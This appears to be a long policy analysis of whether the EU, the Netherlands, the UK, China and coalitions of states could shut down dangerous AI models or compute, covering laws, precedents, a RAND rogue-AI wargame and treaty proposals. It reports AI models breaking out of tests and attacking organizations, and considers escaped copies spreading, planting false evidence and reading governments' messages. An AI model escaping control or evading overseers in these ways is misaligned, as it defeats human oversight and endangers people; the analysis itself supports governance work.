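The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address large-scale risks, including loss of control. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

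The European Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice". If those fail, it has four formal powers:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can request measures, from reducing a risk to withdrawing the model from the market.
4. It can fine the developer.

The European Commission has unusually broad power to evaluate models. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

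Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is weaker than it sounds, because the Act's main penalty for ignoring the request is a fine. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" first, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition cases, which companies often settle in the same way. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by the legal news service MLex (2026), said that the AI Office cannot restrict models at all and that fines are its strongest power. Article 93 contradicts the first claim, but the second is close to the truth.

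Under *Article 101*, that fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of a year's revenue is about 11 days' worth. A fast-growing developer would take in that amount in fewer days, because the fine is based on the previous year's revenue.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission sees a breach of the Act on first examination, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The procedural rules set no waiting period for such an order. A developer might argue in court that these rules cannot let the Commission order what the Act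 only lets it request. No court has yet ruled on this.

### Four months of questions

The Commission's first inquiries have moved slowly. They concern incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of tests and attacked other organizations. Both companies had briefed the Commission by the end of July, according to a report carried by Euronext. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August. More than 30 companies received requests, according to MLex.

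*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot escape, who tests them externally and how the companies monitor their use. In November it requested more information, including how many incidents had occurred and which ones affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

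By early December the Commission still had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Staffing may be one reason for the pace. According to Agence Europe, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect.

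The delay is weak evidence of how the Commission would behave in an emergency, because the incidents were over by the time it could act, so it had no reason to hurry. Still, it has never used the interim power, and nobody knows how long its officials would need to agree on the evidence.

In an open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urge the Commission to be ready to use every measure up to and including removing a model from the market. They also want the EU to check developers' claims about their compute, because the most demanding duties currently depend on what companies report about themselves.

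### Closing a market leaves the data center running

If the Commission made an American developer withdraw a model, the developer would block its European customers. The weights would stay on its servers in Texas, and its staff could keep using and improving them. The lost revenue might persuade a company that cares about its European business. A developer already defying its own government could accept the loss, as it could in a chip cutoff, and use the chips that had served European customers for other work.

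The Commission could do more about copies in Europe, but only indirectly. The AI Act imposes duties on the companies that build, sell and use AI systems, but gives the Commission no authority over the electricity supply of European data centers. National governments control the police, the courts and most emergency powers. Scannell adds that withdrawing a model might make little difference if it was still available on the internet. Europe's greatest leverage over the physical supply is its control of ASML's exports, but restricting them would take effect slowly.

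### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defense, because the AI Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. The incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI has said that the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

However, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That phrase seems to describe a developer deliberately trying out a system outside the laboratory, and it is unclear whether it also covers a laboratory test that accidentally extends into the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

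The Commission also argues that a model may legally be on the market before any customer has seen it. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, which are the ones that matter here. The Commission told MLex that the tests by OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore count, and that it would judge each incident separately.

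*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), an analysis for the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that the Act probably exempts testing a model before a company starts using it for its own work, and probably covers that use. The Act separately exempts models made for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo doubts that this exemption would cover a model that helps a company design its next product, and compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats scientific research as small-scale work under controlled conditions.

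This seems the most sensible reading. It would cover a model that hundreds of engineers already use every day, but not a new model that escapes during its first tests. Geography is also a problem, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use "in the Union". Pistillo argues that the law could still apply if people in the EU used the system's output, but a developer that kept everything in Texas would have a strong case that the law did not apply.

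Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption turned out to be broad. He considers the Commission's case-by-case approach too uncertain for both companies and regulators.

### The Dutch takeover at Nexperia

National governments in Europe can act much faster than the Commission, as the Netherlands showed in 2025. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes billions of simple chips a year, many for cars, and sells them for as little as a few cents each. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia made many of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent most of them to Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting, packaging and testing.

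On September 29, 2025, the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have included Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used it before. Karremans feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech, was moving technology and production capacity to China.

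The order left ownership unchanged but barred Nexperia for a year from moving assets, replacing managers or making other major changes without the minister's consent. Production could continue as normal. On October 1, a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang at the request of other Nexperia executives. Six days later, it gave an independent director a deciding vote and appointed a trustee to manage nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia.

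On October 4, before the Dutch government had announced anything, China's Commerce Ministry responded by banning Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting their products. The company then began to split. The Chinese unit told its employees that they could ignore instructions from Nijmegen, and the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the unit had not paid for them. Carmakers had few spare chips. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico, cut production in the United States and Canada, and estimated the damage at about 150 billion yen ($1 billion), roughly half of Nexperia's annual sales.

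The pressure eased only after President Trump met President Xi Jinping on October 30. Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year, and Beijing began to exempt civilian exports from its ban. On November 19, 50 days after issuing the order, Karremans suspended it and called this a gesture of goodwill. But the court's measures stayed in place, and the two halves of the company kept fighting over wafers and payments. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia's management and left Zhang suspended.

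A Dutch minister took control of Nexperia's main decisions within a day, using an old law that fitted the situation only loosely, and needed no technicians or police to do it. The order formally covered Nexperia's subsidiaries worldwide, but it worked only where the Dutch state could enforce it, and the factory in Dongguan obeyed the Chinese government instead. An AI developer with data centers in two countries could split in the same way, with the foreign part continuing to run the model.

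Like Truman with the steel mills, Karremans had to keep Nexperia's production going, which gave China's export ban time to do damage. A government could stop a training run before such retaliation began, but it would still face the retaliation afterwards, and the Nexperia case may make ministers slower to sign such an order.

### Britain's emergency law

The United Kingdom had already used its power over investment against Nexperia. In November 2022, ministers ordered the company to sell most of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory it had taken over 16 months earlier, and a new owner completed the purchase in March 2024. The power comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021 and depends on a change of ownership or control, so ministers could not use it against a developer just for training a dangerous model.

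In September 2024 the UK government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, alongside power stations and water systems. The designation gives operators more help from officials during an outage or cyberattack, but it gives ministers no new authority to shut down a data center.

The UK's broadest power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It applies when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to energy, communications or health services, so an AI system attacking hospitals would probably qualify. The emergency must have begun or be about to begin, and existing laws must be too slow or too weak to deal with it. A government would find these conditions harder to show for a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

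The government could then make emergency regulations through the King or, if that would cause serious delay, through a senior minister acting alone. The regulations can ban an activity and requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. In principle, these powers cover everything a shutdown would require, including entering the building and wiping the servers. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The penalties for disobedience are light, with a maximum of three months in prison.

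No government used Part 2 in the Act's first twenty years, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, for which Parliament passed a separate law. Officials would therefore be drafting the first Part 2 regulations during a crisis.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025, would create a narrower power. As introduced, it would regulate data centers of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if a company runs the site only for its own use. The technology secretary could direct a regulated operator to take specific steps when a threat to its computer systems endangered national security. The government's examples included closer monitoring and isolating high-risk systems. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

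Such a direction would be suitable if an escaped model had broken into a British data center, because the operator's systems would be under threat. It would be much less suitable for a dangerous training run that the data center's owner had agreed to, since nobody would have compromised the owner's computers. The bill as introduced had no separate power to shut down a data center because of what an AI model might do.

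UK telecommunications law contains a similar power. In its main use, ministers directed 35 companies in October 2022 to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. They allowed more than five years because replacing working equipment is expensive, and they could set a much shorter deadline for disconnecting a server.

Britain can also pass a new law quickly. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, the government recalled Parliament because it feared that British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was about to let the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go cold. The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act was in force by that evening. It let ministers direct how the company used its equipment and, if the company disobeyed, enter the site by force and run the equipment themselves. A government with a large majority could pass a similar law for a data center in a day if the danger were as visible.

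Google DeepMind is also based in London, so British courts can reach many of its managers and researchers. But Google's largest clusters are elsewhere, so a British order might keep people from working on a model without shutting it down.

### What the Chinese state controls

China's government has more direct control over its developers' physical resources than either the EU or the UK. State-owned companies run nearly the whole electricity grid. The state owns all urban land and grants companies the right to use it for limited periods. The state also licenses imports of advanced chips, and the leading domestic chip manufacturer, SMIC, has large state shareholders. Developers must also register a generative AI model with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. Communist Party committees operate inside the large technology firms, and in 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1 percent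 stake and a board seat in an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

In an emergency, China's Emergency Response Law also lets governments requisition equipment and premises, and its Cybersecurity Law lets officials restrict network traffic in a particular area if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. In February 2025 a revised national emergency response plan included AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. The plan assigns responsibilities and grades emergencies at four levels, but it does not specify how officials would recognize a runaway model or who would switch it off.

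There is no public record of Beijing shutting down a frontier AI system in an emergency, but Chinese authorities have used the powers this would require against other computing facilities. On June 18, 2021, officials in Sichuan province told power companies to cut off 26 suspected cryptocurrency mining sites within two days. Like AI data centers, these sites housed rows of specialized chips and used a great deal of electricity. Other provinces issued similar orders that summer.

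The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from about a third in June to zero in July. By September it was back above 20 percent, probably because miners who had hidden their locations during the crackdown stopped hiding them. Although the Chinese state controls the grid, it had missed or tolerated many of the smaller sites.

The Chinese government can also stop companies through their licenses. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 they removed the ride-hailing company Didi's app from Chinese app stores, within days of the company's listing in New York. Neither company challenged the decision in court. A Chinese AI developer would also be unlikely to defy an order openly, so the difficulty would be persuading officials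 to issue one.

Chinese emergency planning has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper from November 2025, finds that the first two still lack concrete procedures for AI. It proposes borrowing from the safety policies that leading international developers have written for themselves. A developer would test each model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and each level of danger would trigger protective measures agreed in advance. This would give officials a threshold for acting, but it would depend on honest tests. The paper also focuses more on preventing an emergency than on ending one.

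China's physical control also stops at its borders. Chinese companies rent chips in Indonesia and Japan, where Beijing could order them to stop using the chips but could not cut the power itself. Many of China's best models are free to download. If one proved dangerous, the state could shut down every copy in China within days, but thousands could still be running abroad.

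## Could several states together shut down compute spread across their territories?

The United States and China could together shut down about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Shutting down the rest would take many more governments, and no treaty obliges any of them to help. The number of governments needed depends on what they want to stop, because a frontier training run usually takes place in one country but copies of a finished model can run almost anywhere.

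### Where the compute is

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there. The other 18 percent or so is in the rest of the world.

The five largest known AI data centers are all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's late-2026 figures, which come mainly from satellite images and permits. The table adds a large Malaysian site for comparison. The power figures cover the computers but not their cooling.

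| Site | Owner or operator | Power | Compute in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 1,246 megawatts | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 megawatts | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 megawatts | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 megawatts | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 megawatts | 769,000 |
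| Nusajaya, Johor Bahru, Malaysia | DayOne | 473 megawatts | Not listed |

Colossus 2 alone has about 85 percent as much compute as OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. But the list may be missing some large foreign sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, and most of its sites are American. Even when analysts find a site, they often cannot tell which developer is renting it.

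According to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), China has only three of the 60 or so largest sites. One of its big sites, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. That would still be about 100,000 H100 equivalents, roughly the upper figure Barnett gives for a frontier training run.

The Gulf's largest project is a joint Emirati and American campus near Abu Dhabi. It is planned for 5 gigawatts, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt, and the Emirati company G42 leads the consortium building it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Two buildings are finished so far and will supply 200 megawatts once tested, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

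The UAE may split up the campus. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the country in March 2026, and Iran's armed forces later named the campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the UAE is now planning a network of smaller sites, some underground and protected by air defenses. Reuters could not establish whether officials had approved the plan. If the plan goes ahead, foreign governments will find the sites harder to count and inspect.

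Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Europe 2031 is a project that writes scenarios about Europe's future, so its figure is only a rough guide.

The American share could fall. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. It argues that such resistance is pushing companies to look abroad, where Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing for their business.

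For now, the US government has leverage over compute outside its territory because American companies own many of the foreign sites. An order to Amazon's headquarters might stop its servers in Abu Dhabi without the Emirati government's approval. But such an order works only if the host government lets local staff obey it, as the Dutch government found with Nexperia's factory in China.

### How many states each task needs

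Frontier training still needs very large numbers of chips working together. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers also link sites. Microsoft, for example, has connected its Fairwater data centers in Georgia and Wisconsin with a dedicated fiber network so they can share a training job. Both sites are in the United States, so one government could order both to stop.

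Serving is much easier to spread out. Cloud companies already run popular models in many countries, partly to give customers faster replies, and a stolen copy needs only a few servers. The tasks therefore call for different groups of states:

| Task | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Stop one American developer's training run | Usually the United States alone |
| Stop frontier training by every developer | At least the United States and China, and perhaps the Gulf states once their large sites open |
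| Withdraw a model that a willing developer serves worldwide | The developer, if it controls every copy |
| Stop escaped copies | Every state where a copy is running, and nobody may have the full list |

Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models in June 2026 was an example of the third task. After one letter from Washington, the company cut off users in every country, and no foreign government had to act. States need to act together mainly when copies of a model have escaped or when developers in several countries must all stop.

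### What a joint shutdown requires

If an escaped model is running in ten countries, their governments first need to warn each other. The developer will probably notice the problem first and tell its own government, which may hesitate to share details that reveal how capable the model is or how its intelligence agencies work. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that governments cannot coordinate against threats they don't know about, and that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail.

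The governments then have to agree on the cause. Chatham House notes that they sometimes do, as when the UK and the EU jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024. But it also points to the arguments over the origin of Covid-19, which divided governments and fed conspiracy theories. An AI system that could plant false evidence would make agreement even harder.

Each government must also issue an order, valid under its own law, to a company that controls the machines. The Johor Bahru site is in Malaysia, but its operator, DayOne, is headquartered in Singapore, and the customers may be in other countries. Malaysian officials could cut the site's power without asking anyone abroad, but they might need help from the operator, the customer and the original developer to find out which racks held the model.

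If one country began its shutdown an hour before its neighbor, the model would have time to send four complete copies of itself across the border over a fast connection. Governments would therefore want to agree on an exact time and disconnect the networks first. They would also have to keep the plan secret from the model, which might be reading their messages.

Finally, each state will want proof that the others complied. Thermal images could show whether a large site had stopped running, but not whether a few rented servers had. Epoch AI says it may be missing many data centers below 100 megawatts. Inspectors or chip location checks could help, but only with chips a government already knew about.

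### A wargame about an unknown attacker

The need to agree on the cause dominated a 2025 RAND wargame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the two-hour exercise, held over two months starting that spring. The 50 participants played senior US officials advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations.

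In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water systems and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread across the world's computer systems and are taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

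The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

- If China had attacked, they saw it as an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also keep China from moving in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before it spread.

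The players considered these responses incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking it for deep cooperation. They looked for steps that would be useful no matter who was responsible, and suggested isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

In all four runs, players doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of vulnerable systems, and they wanted plans for targeted shutdowns. They also wanted to set up a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI before any crisis began. In one run, players warned that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications, so governments might not be able to trust a message that seemed to come from an ally.

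The exercise is good evidence that American officials could lose time deciding whom to blame. It is much weaker evidence about whether a joint shutdown would work, because nobody played China or any other foreign government. The organizers also told the players the true cause after a week. In a real crisis, finding the cause might take longer, and the Chinese government might not accept the American explanation.

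### The chance that every state acts

A simple calculation shows why many writers are pessimistic about large coalitions. If each of *n* states acts in time with probability *p*, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them act is:

*P*(all act) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

With ten states that are each 90 percent reliable, the result is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent. The table gives other combinations:

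| Chance that each state acts | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Even a 90 percent chance of success is a generous estimate for one state. If a government had to complete five steps to shut down its sites, it would need about a 98 percent chance of success at each one to reach 90 percent overall, since 0.98<sup>5</sup> is roughly 0.90.

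But independence is a poor assumption, because governments watch the same evidence and each other. Suppose that in 85 percent of crises the danger is so obvious that each state acts with probability 0.99. In the other 15 percent the evidence is confusing, and each acts with probability 0.39. Each state still acts 90 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all ten act is much higher than before:

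0.85 × 0.99<sup>10</sup> + 0.15 × 0.39<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.77

Governments can also discourage each other from acting. Each might wait for the others to go first, or one might see an advantage in continuing while its rivals stop. If exactly one of the ten states held out each time, and each was equally likely to do so, every state would act 90 percent of the time but the ten would never all act together. The chance of ten states acting together when each is 90 percent reliable could be anywhere from zero to 90 percent, depending on how their decisions are connected. Shared evidence and agreed triggers can therefore matter as much as the reliability of each government.

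### What a partial shutdown would achieve

The formula also treats anything short of complete success as failure. If every state acts with probability 0.9, the average share of the world's compute that stops is 90 percent, whether or not their decisions are connected. The actual share depends heavily on whether the United States takes part. By Epoch AI's figures, a shutdown without it could stop at most 28 percent of the world's compute, while a shutdown missing only a typical small state would stop nearly all of it.

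A partial shutdown could greatly reduce the immediate harm from escaped copies of an AI system. Suppose 10,000 copies were running on 32 H100s each, or 320,000 chips. If the states hosting 90 percent of those chips shut them down, 1,000 copies would remain. They could do only a tenth as much work at once, and investigators would have fewer places to search. But the remaining copies might spread again unless cloud companies in the other countries refused to rent to them.

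Stopping all frontier training is harder if only some states take part. Liang gives about 12 million H100 equivalents as 27 percent of the world's AI compute in July 2026, which implies a total of about 44 million. A state with 1 percent of that would have about 440,000, over four times the upper figure Barnett gives for a frontier training run. It would still need skilled researchers and enough of those chips in linked sites, and many states lack one or both. But a few states that refused to join could defeat a long halt, even if the shutdown stopped nearly all the world's compute on the first day.

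If joint action failed, a single powerful state might consider more desperate measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that the United States might attempt alone: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system. Each had severe limits, and Vermeer concluded that governments should coordinate before a crisis.

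### Treaties and plans made in advance

Barnett and Scher argue that it "should be uncontroversial" for humanity to be able to stop AI development in a coordinated way. Their proposed Off Switch would let states monitor frontier AI work and enforce limits on it. Barnett and Scher want it eventually used for an international halt, which they think might last decades while researchers learned to build advanced AI safely. Governments that doubt the need for a halt could use the monitoring against terrorism and other threats.

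Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three alternatives: a US government project that races for global dominance, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival projects. They rate the risk of loss of control as high for the first two. The standoff needs less cooperation than a treaty but could escalate into war. They admit that their plan would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy. The ratings are their own judgments, and someone who thought loss of control unlikely would probably rank the options differently.

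In November 2025, Scher, Barnett and two colleagues at MIRI followed this with a full draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and move any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents into a monitored facility. It would also restrict research that could make dangerous training possible with less compute. The four acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

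An agreement led by two countries makes good sense because they hold about 82 percent of the compute, and two states are far more likely to act together than ten. Other governments would have to join for a lasting halt, but the two could stop most of the largest training runs while they negotiated.

Chatham House makes the more modest proposal that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now and sign them when a crisis creates the political will. The drafts would fix the main obligations, leave some parts adjustable, and rely on existing institutions for enforcement where possible. Governments could also agree on "red lines" that would trigger a response, set up emergency hotlines, and form joint technical teams, starting with allies that already share intelligence.

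The main precedent for a joint shutdown agreement is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added a group of powerful greenhouse gases to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A US-led draft was ready years before governments adopted it. This shows that a prepared text can save time, but countries are phasing out those gases over decades. An AI emergency might allow only hours, so governments would need to have signed the agreement and rehearsed the shutdown beforehand.

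### Verification, defection and sovereignty

Inspectors verifying a halt could start with the largest sites, which are hard to hide, and track new chips from the few factories that make them. They would not need to find every chip at once, which is the best reply to skeptics who doubt that anyone could verify a halt. This approach would work well against frontier training in its present form, but less well if algorithms kept improving or developers split their training among many small sites. It also could not prove that nobody had kept a copy of a model's weights on a portable drive.

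A state might also sign an agreement and then cheat, hoping to gain a military or economic lead while its rivals paused. Other members could cut off its chip supply, but export controls work slowly and the state might already have enough chips. Most governments would have their own reasons to shut down a rogue system spreading through every country's networks, since it would threaten them too. The temptation to cheat would be stronger if the project were still under its developer's control and merely looked risky, because a rival government could persuade itself that the risk was small and the gain large.

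Sovereignty is another obstacle, because few governments would let a foreign official switch off data centers that their hospitals, banks or armed forces depend on. A treaty could avoid this by letting each state control its own shutdown switch and having it promise to use the switch when an agreed trigger occurred. That would make the treaty easier to sign, but members could still refuse to act when the trigger occurred. Chatham House would leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until governments bring an agreement into force. This would let drafting begin sooner, but if a crisis came first, governments would have to settle those questions in the middle of it.

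Military computing is the hardest part of this problem. According to Stan, the proposals for the UAE's new network include putting its most sensitive military work inside mountains. A government that puts computers inside mountains to keep them running during a war is unlikely to let foreign inspectors in, or to switch the computers off because another country warns of a danger.

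## Would a government act against its own leading developer?

The US government has forced a leading American developer to take models offline once, in June 2026, when it acted against Anthropic, which was already in a public feud with the Pentagon. A president would probably be slower to act against a company he saw as a partner. AI investment supports economic growth, the armed forces use these companies' models, and officials fear losing a race with China. These are strong reasons not to halt the whole industry, but they apply much less to stopping one dangerous model for a few weeks.

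### The race with China

In late May 2026, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" and that it would get in the way of winning the AI race, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Trump still signed his order on reviewing frontier models a few days later.

Stopping one company for a short time would only slightly reduce the country's lead. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and the company's American competitors would keep working. Anthropic's American staff could still use both models in June, so the order led to a greater loss of customers than of research time.

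The fear of losing ground to China is more reasonable when the proposal is a long halt for every American developer, because China could catch up unless it stopped too. It would also be reasonable if one developer were far ahead of the rest, since stopping that company would give up most of the national lead. But Beijing cracked down on Ant Group and Didi when both were among China's most successful companies, despite competing with the United States.

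### AI's share of economic growth

AI investment accounted for about a third of US growth in the first quarter of 2026. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent, and Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen estimate that AI spending contributed about 0.73 of a percentage point, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Their paper, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), pieces together evidence from public data because the national accounts have no separate line for AI.

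Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the bank ING, reaches a similar figure. Computers and software made up 44 percent of US economic growth in the year to the second quarter. Subtracting net imports of computers and chips lowers this to 36 percent, which Knightley rounds down to a third because some of the equipment is unrelated to AI. Higher estimates usually don't subtract these imports.

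The stock market also affects household spending. Knightley calculates that American households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, that adds about $500 billion in spending over three and a half years. A fall in share prices would reduce spending. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that a 7 percent drop in the S&P 500 between June and December would leave household wealth flat for the year and take about two-thirds of a percentage point off growth. In IMF (2026) modeling, a moderate fall in AI shares combined with tighter credit reduces global growth by 0.4 percent.

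A president would not want to cause a fall like that, especially before an election. But most of AI's contribution to growth comes from building and equipping data centers, which would continue if one model went offline. The damage would depend on whether investors expected more orders to follow. They seem to have taken the June order calmly. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion shortly before the order, and by late September a leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The higher figure was the company's hope, not a price anyone had paid, but the company could hardly have proposed it if investors had deserted it.

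The government has also tied itself to the industry's success. *The Big AI State*, a policy brief by Chen for the research institute Data & Society, describes how the Trump administration has reduced the risks of building data centers, opened foreign markets for American AI and bought stakes in companies that supply the industry. The best-known stake is about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. In July 2025, Trump called the industry a "beautiful baby" that the country had to help grow. Shutting down part of the industry would embarrass officials who have promoted it so publicly, and the government would share in the losses.

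### The military's suppliers

The armed forces would not want to lose models they use in operations. xAI has already cited the military's use of Grok in court.

An earlier dispute suggests how much protection this gives. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them. SpaceX now also owns xAI.

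The military's use of Claude did not protect Anthropic in its February dispute with the Pentagon. But Trump gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, and other developers were eager to supply a replacement. By contrast, no other company could launch as many satellites as SpaceX at the time. A developer is probably safest when the military has no substitute for its product.

A shutdown would not necessarily cut off the armed forces immediately. An order covering only Anthropic's servers, for example, would leave copies of Claude running on the Pentagon's own systems. Generals would find such an order easier to accept, but if the model itself were dangerous, those copies would still pose a risk.

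### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies and their investors have become major political donors. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, raised about $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to a fund that supports Trump. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

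This money probably affects legislation more than emergencies, because a donor has months to work against a bill but may have only hours to argue against a shutdown. In an emergency, influence depends on who can get a senior official on the phone. Amazon's chief executive used such access in June to warn about Fable 5, and a favored developer could use it to ask for a delay.

### Hospitals, businesses and users

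In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines canceled around 7,000 flights over several days. Losing an AI service would be different because customers' own computers would still start, but a company that had replaced staff with AI agents might have nobody left who could do the work by hand.

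It is hard to measure how many organizations are in that position. Bank data in Knightley's article show that only 2 or 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools. Chen cites a 2025 survey in which nearly eight in ten companies used generative AI and about as many saw no effect on profits. Many of those companies could have managed without it for a while, but businesses have since handed much more work to AI agents.

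Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a mild test because the models were three days old, so few customers had built anything important around them, and Anthropic's older models stayed online. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do much more damage, and officials might not know how much until customers complained.

### Doubts about the danger

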